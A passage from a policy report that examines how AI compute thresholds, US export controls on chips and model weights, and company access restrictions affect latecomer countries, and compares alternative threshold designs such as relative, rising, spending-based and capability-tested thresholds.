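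Cloud companies also take less legal risk than banks when they serve a small customer, provided that the 12 million TPP limit applies to each customer separately. A bank can break the law by processing one small payment for the wrong person, but a customer renting eight H100s is far below the limit. If the limit applies to all D:5 customers in a data centre combined, the risk is closer to the one banks faced, and a provider's simplest response is to refuse the whole country group. It would lose very little revenue by doing so, except from Chinese customers.

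Kenyan customers therefore have less reason to worry than Congolese ones, judging by the banking evidence. A Kenyan start-up will probably have to fill in more forms and may pay slightly more, but providers have a commercial reason to keep serving a country where no licence is needed. A Congolese start-up could lose access to some providers even though its rental is legal. By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, which is too short to show whether this is happening.

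## Access to frontier models and open weights

A developer that cannot buy or rent many chips can still adapt an open-weight model without involving the original developer. Several national programmes work this way. They could therefore lose out if a law or a company decision stopped leading developers from releasing open-weight models, even if the programmes themselves stayed far below every threshold.

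### National models that start from someone else's weights

Singapore's government funds SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. AI Singapore trained the first version from scratch, in sizes of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Later versions start from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a recent version, made by further training a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters.

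TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) gives enough detail about one version to compare the two developers' contributions. Alibaba had trained the original model, which has about 32 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. The Singapore version added 100 billion tokens of South-East Asian text. The usual formula gives:

- original training: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP
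- added training: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP

Under the earlier assumptions, renting the chips would cost about $9.7 million for the original model and $27,000 for the addition. Singapore got a model of nearly the same scale as Apertus for about 0.3% of the compute.

Singapore could have paid for the larger run. Tan (2025), a senior minister of state, put the budget for SEA-LION and a second family of models at S$70 million, a little over US$50 million, in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. That budget also has to cover staff and data, but Singapore still seems to have chosen a smaller run to save money rather than because it had to. Tan said SEA-LION was not a frontier model competing on global leaderboards.

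AI Singapore has already used models from three companies for SEA-LION, so it could probably cope if one of them stopped releasing weights. If all three stopped, it could keep using the models it had downloaded, but future versions of SEA-LION would fall further behind the frontier.

The United Arab Emirates has moved in the opposite direction. Dataconomy's *MBZUAI unveils K2 Think reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5* (2025) describes how MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, trained Alibaba's model on worked examples of long reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In January 2026, the university announced a second version based on its own 70-billion-parameter model and called it fully sovereign (MBZUAI, 2026). Using Alibaba's weights let the university release a reasoning model while it was still developing its own base model.

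### South Korea's dispute over "from scratch"

South Korea's national AI project excludes fine-tuned foreign models. The science ministry requires a Korean developer to do everything from designing the model to pretraining it, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*.

In January 2026 this rule led to accusations against three of the five competing teams. The most serious accusation was against Naver Cloud, which had used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models. An encoder is a separate network that turns images or sound into a form the language model can process. According to Digital Today, Naver replied that it had developed the model's core engine entirely by itself and that its main entry was a different model.

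The ministry was not persuaded. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that Naver failed the sovereignty requirement because of the encoder weights. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that the first round should have eliminated only the last-placed team, NC AI. The ministry removed both Naver and NC AI, and The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the ministry planned to recruit a replacement.

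The head of another company accused Upstage of deriving its whole model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, after finding 96.8% similarity in certain parameters that help keep the network's signals in a stable range. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Upstage held a public session the next day and opened its training records. Upstage stayed in the competition, as did SK Telecom, whose critics had pointed out similarities between its model and a DeepSeek model. SK Telecom said the similarities were only in the code for running the model.

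In practice, the ministry objected to parameters that a foreign company had trained, but did not disqualify teams for similar code. Its rule protects the project if it later loses access to foreign weights, but makes the project more dependent on chips because each team has to do its own pretraining.

### The American control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first American export control on model weights, under ECCN 4E091. It covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about twice the training compute of the most advanced models then available, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Open-weight models were exempt at any level of compute.

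A company could also build a closed model on an open one without coming under the control if the added training did not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the combined total, whichever was higher. A developer could add about 3.3 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 10^26, using computing power rented for roughly $47 million. An adaptation like Singapore's would have been far below the limit.

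The control had a second exemption, which was supposed to grow as open models improved. Perkins Coie describes it in terms of compute:

limit = the larger of 10^26 and the minimum compute needed to match the best open-weight model

Suppose matching the best open model's performance took at least 4 × 10^26 training operations. Closed models trained with less than that would be exempt. But if better algorithms cut that minimum to a third over the next year and no better open model appeared, the exemption limit would fall to about 1.3 × 10^26. The limit would rise only if open models improved faster than training became more efficient.

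Other lawyers describe this exemption in terms of performance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says it covered closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The difference could matter to an inexperienced latecomer. If a laboratory used 5 × 10^26 operations inefficiently, its model might be weaker than the best open one. That model would be exempt under the performance test but not under the compute test.

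In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), Gibson Dunn also expected the Bureau of Industry and Security to raise the 10^26 figure over time. The rule therefore supports the defenders' prediction that regulators would let a threshold rise. But for most countries, the consequences of crossing this threshold were far more serious than testing and disclosure.

Companies based in the United States and its 18 closest allies could receive controlled weights without a licence if they stored them securely. Everyone else needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse. An American cloud company could therefore have held the weights in a Malaysian data centre without a licence, but a Malaysian company would have needed one. The Malaysian company could still have used the model over a network, as the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) did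 not prohibit this.

The rule also applied to closed models that foreign developers trained on controlled American chips. If a Swiss laboratory had trained one with more than 10^26 operations, it would have needed an American licence to send the model's weights to a customer in Singapore. It could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the weights, but that would have meant giving the model away instead of selling it.

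Data-centre operators that wanted larger chip allocations also had to agree to get the bureau's permission before training closed models using more than 10^26 operations, if the training was for companies from outside the allied group or took place outside the allied countries. Gibson Dunn reports that the bureau set allocations for operators from other countries about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models would need. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas (2025) interprets the aim as keeping second-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier.

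This is the best evidence for the critics' claim that frontier rules can stop latecomers from catching up. But the restriction came from an export control, and none of the safety laws in force contains anything similar.

According to Morrison Foerster, the Commerce Department never enforced the control and removed ECCN 4E091, along with most of the Diffusion Rule, in November 2026. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls the control largely symbolic because of its exemptions. That description is fair for anyone who used open models, but not for a foreign laboratory hoping to sell a closed model above the threshold.

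### Restrictions that companies impose themselves

A company can withhold its best model even when no export control requires it to. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. These organisations were meant to use it to secure their own software. A bank or ministry outside this group could not get access, however little compute it used. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, but its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Most customers waited about two months and then got a more restricted model.

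Some companies also exclude customers by nationality. Anthropic does not serve China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. A subsidiary in Singapore can therefore lose access because of where its parent is based, as it can under American chip licences.

The terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. This rules out the most direct form of distillation, even where the law would allow it. A latecomer can instead distil an open-weight model if its licence permits, but open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed ones.

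Latecomers would lose much more if the leaders stopped selling their best models. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that many no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If companies withheld their best models but kept using them for research, Howard's complaint that leaders hold others back would be much stronger.

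Threshold duties give companies little reason to keep a model to themselves. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that did so would avoid the release report but not the risk assessments, and it would lose all the revenue from selling the model.

### Whether threshold duties have kept open models off the market

Europe is the most likely place to find an open-weight model withheld because of a compute threshold. Developers have excluded the EU from the licences of several open-weight models, but most of these models fell below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The table estimates their training compute by applying the usual formula to the parameter and token counts that the developers published.

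| Open-weight model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Does the licence exclude the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | no |
| Hunyuan-Large (Tencent) | November 2024 | 2.2 × 10^24 | yes |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 | yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | yes |

Meta offered Europeans Llama 3.1, which was trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of compute, but withheld two Llama 4 models that were well below the threshold. Llama 3.1 handles only text, whereas the Llama 4 models also process images. When Meta first announced in 2024 that it would keep models that process images out of the EU, it blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. At the time it was in dispute with European privacy regulators over training on people's Facebook and Instagram posts. Privacy law therefore explains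 Meta's choices better than the compute threshold does.

All four models came out before the AI Act's duties for model developers began in August 2025, so the companies could only have been reacting to duties they expected. The lighter duties at 10^23 FLOP, particularly those on copyright and training data, might also have influenced them. There is still no clear public case of a developer withholding an open-weight model because of the duties at 10^25 FLOP, but a company that quietly decided not to train or release one would leave little evidence.

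Commercial reasons can explain much of what companies keep closed. Alibaba releases many Qwen models but kept its largest 2025 model, Qwen3-Max, behind a paid service. A company that publishes its best weights lets rivals sell access to the same model, but it may also gain users and influence. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that the Chinese company Baidu moved from a closed strategy to releasing some of its flagship models openly.

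American federal policy has so far favoured open weights. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the government finalised the framework without publishing it, and that the framework apparently excludes open-weight models. But Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending it to cover them.

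An extension could delay American open-weight models, including some that a programme like Singapore's might want to use. The industry has argued for keeping such models widely available. In a letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, supporters called open weights an important part of the foundation for AI across the American economy.

### Whether Chinese models make up for the restrictions

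The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and are only months behind the frontier. Latecomers can download these models, which is a strong argument against the worry that American restrictions will leave them with nothing. If the lag is six months and the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the lag is equivalent to about a doubling of compute. Very few national programmes could get that close by training their own models.

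Open-weight models are also powerful enough to be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. A latecomer can use such abilities for good, for example to test its own software, but they also give governments a reason to restrict future releases.

Running a large model still takes hardware. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter, but a server with eight H100s has only 640. A Malaysian university would have to compress the model or get a second server and an American licence for both servers. It could also use Chinese chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains that Chinese chip makers can adapt their products directly to published weights,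 although matching one Nvidia chip takes four from Huawei and production is limited.

Chinese open-weight models may be good enough for a hospital or ministry that wants a capable model under its own control. They are less useful to a country that wants to reach the frontier, because it would still have to train beyond the downloaded model. It would also depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish. Beijing has signalled that it will govern open-weight models in tiers. If stricter rules applied to the strongest models, programmes that had switched from Llama to Qwen might have to switch again or settle for weaker models.

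## Ways to write thresholds that spare latecomers

A legislature could spare latecomers from frontier duties by tying the threshold to the largest training run, raising it over time, basing it on the developer's spending instead of its compute, or exempting models that tests show to be less capable. None of these designs gives latecomers access to chips or cloud time, which would take a separate guarantee.

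Suppose a national laboratory trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP in 2029, when the largest run so far has used 10^28. The run would cost $140 million in chip rental on the earlier assumptions, or about $50 million by 2029 if prices keep halving every 2.1 years. If today's laws were still in force, the model would be well above the EU threshold, and the laboratory would have to meet the heavy duties there. In California and New York, a laboratory with little revenue would have to publish a short report and report serious incidents. South Korea would probably exempt the laboratory because its model would not be state of the art.

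| Design | Threshold in 2029 | Is the laboratory covered? | What must it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the largest run so far | 10^27 FLOP | no | no frontier duties |
| 10^26, doubled every year from 2026 | 8 × 10^26 FLOP | no | no frontier duties |
| 10^25, doubled every year from 2026 | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | yes | all the heavy duties |
| Spending on AI research and development | $1 billion a year | no | no frontier duties |
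| Compute filter, then a capability test | 10^25 FLOP | yes, unless the test releases it | notify the regulator and test the model |
| Guaranteed access | none | depends on the threshold law | pay for the chips and meet any conditions |

The laboratory would be closer to the leaders than a hundredfold gap in compute suggests. If each year the largest runs grow fourfold and training methods become three times as efficient, the combined effect equals a twelvefold yearly increase in compute. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about 22 months. If the laboratory used compute as efficiently as the leaders, its model would therefore be about as capable as the best one from 2027.

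### Tying the threshold to the largest run

Kumar and Manning describe how a relative threshold might work. Every three months, the regulator would look up the largest model trained so far. Until the next update, extra reporting or transparency duties would apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The laboratory would be exempt in 2029 and could increase its compute almost tenfold before losing the exemption.

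A threshold tied to the largest training run so far can never fall, because that maximum can only grow. A developer that planned a run below the threshold could be sure it would still be below it a year later. But the regulator would need to know how much compute the leaders had used, which companies often keep secret.

The drawback for safety is that, as the threshold rises, it stops covering models with dangerous abilities. A regulator might decide in 2027 that the best model could help someone build a biological weapon, and require its developer to test and secure it. Two years later, the same developer could release a model with the same ability without having to do either. That would be reasonable if defences had improved, but the threshold would rise whether they had or not. Kumar and Manning say the choice between a relative and an absolute threshold depends partly on whether the risk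 comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

A single company could also raise the threshold for everyone else by training a much larger model. If it used 10^29 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^28 FLOP at the next reset, and rivals that had trained models with 5 × 10^27 FLOP would be exempt from its duties even though those models were no safer than before.

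No AI safety law in force has a numerical threshold of this kind. The closest American precedent was the rising limit in the export control on model weights, which the Commerce Department has removed. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities and South Korea's state-of-the-art condition express the same idea in words.

Some policy groups would define frontier models by capability instead of compute. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a capability-based definition and update it regularly. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) accepts training compute as a workable proxy but also wants definitions that focus on capability and change over time.

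Cohere suggested covering models that score in the upper percentiles on regularly updated tests, with separate comparisons for different types of model. The laboratory's model, with abilities two years behind the frontier, would probably fall outside the top group. But a percentile covers more models as the field grows. A rule covering the top tenth would apply to five models out of 50 but 50 out of 500, so the release of many weak models could bring a middling national model into the covered group.

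### Raising a fixed number

A law could instead set a numerical threshold now and raise it on fixed dates. Developers would then know years ahead what it would be, which they cannot know with a relative threshold.

Whether a rising threshold exempts the laboratory depends heavily on where it starts. If it starts at 10^26, any increase would be enough. The EU would have to raise its 10^25 threshold more than tenfold by 2029 to do the same, slightly more than doubling it every year. A schedule that looked generous could therefore still leave the laboratory with the full set of duties.

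A schedule also commits the regulator before it knows what future models can do. If the threshold doubles and training methods become three times as efficient each year, the effective compute available to an exempt developer grows sixfold a year, or 216-fold in three years. The regulator could cancel an increase if a dangerous ability appeared, but then developers could no longer rely on the schedule.

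No law in force sets its threshold increases in advance. The closest is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The version introduced in July starts with a compute threshold of 10^26 and lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The official must review them at least every two years, and any increase takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

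This would stop the regulator from lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, which is what critics fear most. But the bill requires the official to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking algorithmic efficiency into account. If a 10^25 FLOP model became that dangerous, the official could not extend the threshold to it unless Congress changed the law.

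According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill with four cosponsors from both parties. Trahan has since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three serious federal bills.

### Looking at the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, July 2025) that frontier rules should apply to large companies rather than to particular models. Their sample legal text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and say a law could count only spending on compute or combine spending with a compute threshold.

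They argue partly that training compute is becoming harder to define. Regulators have to decide whether to count failed runs, synthetic data and any learning that continues after release. They might also have to decide what to do when a covered model produces a better design that its developer uses to train a smaller model below the threshold. The list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models, so a spending threshold should need fewer updates.

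Companies could try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle this, since banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

The laboratory would be exempt even if staff and experiments cost nine times as much as its main run, because it would then spend about $500 million in 2029, half the $1 billion limit. If its spending passed that limit, its duties would depend on the rest of the law. The paper leaves those duties open and describes a range from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

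This design would miss a cheap but capable model from a small developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 1047. A spending test would have covered o1-mini because OpenAI spends so much, but not an identical model from a small laboratory. The gap would also widen as computing gets cheaper. At the 2029 price, $1 billion would rent enough chips for a run of nearly 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which even the relative threshold would cover.

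The paper accepts that a spending test may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. It says "we do not have any very good answer" to the question of how to regulate those models. It mentions strict limits on using and possessing powerful models, but raises concerns about personal liberty and doubts that such limits would work without close international coordination. It expresses more confidence in investing heavily to protect critical infrastructure. For latecomers, limits on possession could be much worse than a compute threshold because they would also apply to people who had only downloaded a model.

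Financial tests are already common in American laws and draft bills. Maldonado reports that Illinois matches California's definition, which includes a $500 million revenue test. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier federal draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, that went further. It would have exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from even the basic duties for frontier developers, so a national laboratory that gave its model away would have had none of those duties.

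The July version of the FRONTIER Act sorts developers above 10^26 by both revenue and AI spending, counting affiliates and the previous 36 months:

| Class of developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

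The spending condition would help a laboratory whose government also owns an oil company, because the oil revenue would matter only if the whole group had also spent $1 billion on AI. But the bill counts security and evaluation as AI spending, so a developer just below the limit could stay under it by doing less safety work.

### Testing the model after the compute filter

The EU's procedure for contesting the systemic-risk label is a version of the two-stage design that Heim and Koessler favour. A laboratory contesting the label would have to notify the Commission and prepare evidence about its model's abilities. The heavy duties would still apply unless the Commission accepted its case.

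Whether the test helps latecomers depends on what it compares the model with. Under the EU's relative definition, a model two years behind would have a good chance of release, but this has the same safety drawback as a relative threshold. If the test instead measured whether the model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, the laboratory might fail in 2029 for the same reason that a leading company would have failed in 2027. This would be safer, but latecomers would gain nothing from being behind.

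A test can also miss an ability the model has. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the rules apply only to models with dangerous properties, developers have an incentive not to look for them. A compute filter forces them to look, but a developer that wants to be released from the rules still benefits from a weak test. Outside evaluators would help, but they are scarce even in rich countries.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began in August. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 48 new models will pass 10^25 FLOP in 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on an AI company's proposal to rely on private assessors, which would require building an industry from scratch. It suggests that the government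 could test models faster and more independently while there are only about five frontier laboratories. Demand for assessors is already rising. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

A poor country may have no qualified evaluators. Its laboratory would have to compete with the largest AI companies to hire foreign ones, and a sovereign programme might not want to give foreigners access to its model. Tests also don't cost less for developers with smaller budgets. A $5 million evaluation would add about 10% to the cost of the laboratory's run but only 0.1% to that of a 10^28 run. Regulators could avoid this by testing latecomers' models free of charge or accepting results from another country's institute. Otherwise a capable laboratory might remain under the heavy duties because it could not afford to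 show that it should be exempt.

### Guaranteeing access to chips and cloud

The other designs all assume that the laboratory has already trained its model, so only a guarantee of access addresses the problem of getting enough chips to train it. Training it in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s or an equivalent number of newer chips. If the laboratory were in Malaysia or Brazil, its supplier would need an American licence to ship them, regardless of where the EU or California had set its threshold. If a Congolese laboratory rented chips abroad, the data centre would need a licence too.

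Legislators can spare small cloud customers some checks by leaving cloud companies out of safety laws, though this doesn't affect export licences. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws put duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would have put them on compute providers and auditors as well.

A real guarantee would have to specify how many chips a laboratory could buy or rent, and on what grounds a government or company could cut it off. The American government came closest with the small-order allowance in the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, but the 1,700 H100s a year it allowed would have met only about 5% of the laboratory's needs. Washington approved the large orders for G42 and Humain case by case, so other countries cannot claim the same treatment.

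California's SB 53 is the only threshold law described here that offers computing power, through the planned CalCompute cluster. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee does not say how many chips the cluster would have, and it is meant for California, not laboratories abroad. None of the federal bills described here promises chips or cloud time to foreign latecomers either.

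Guaranteed access creates safety risks of its own. More developers could train powerful models, and governments would find it harder to slow AI development in an emergency by restricting chips. A buyer might also pass the chips on to someone else. Renting reduces these risks because the provider can stop the service, but a laboratory that the provider can cut off at any time has little more assurance of access than it has now.

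A government could instead promise the laboratory enough cloud time for a 10^26 run on the condition that it agreed to safety tests. The government might also agree to cut off access only for specific violations and allow the laboratory to appeal. The laboratory would accept duties that a relative threshold would have exempted it from, in return for computing power that an exemption could not provide. It would still have to pay the $50 million unless the government also subsidised the price.
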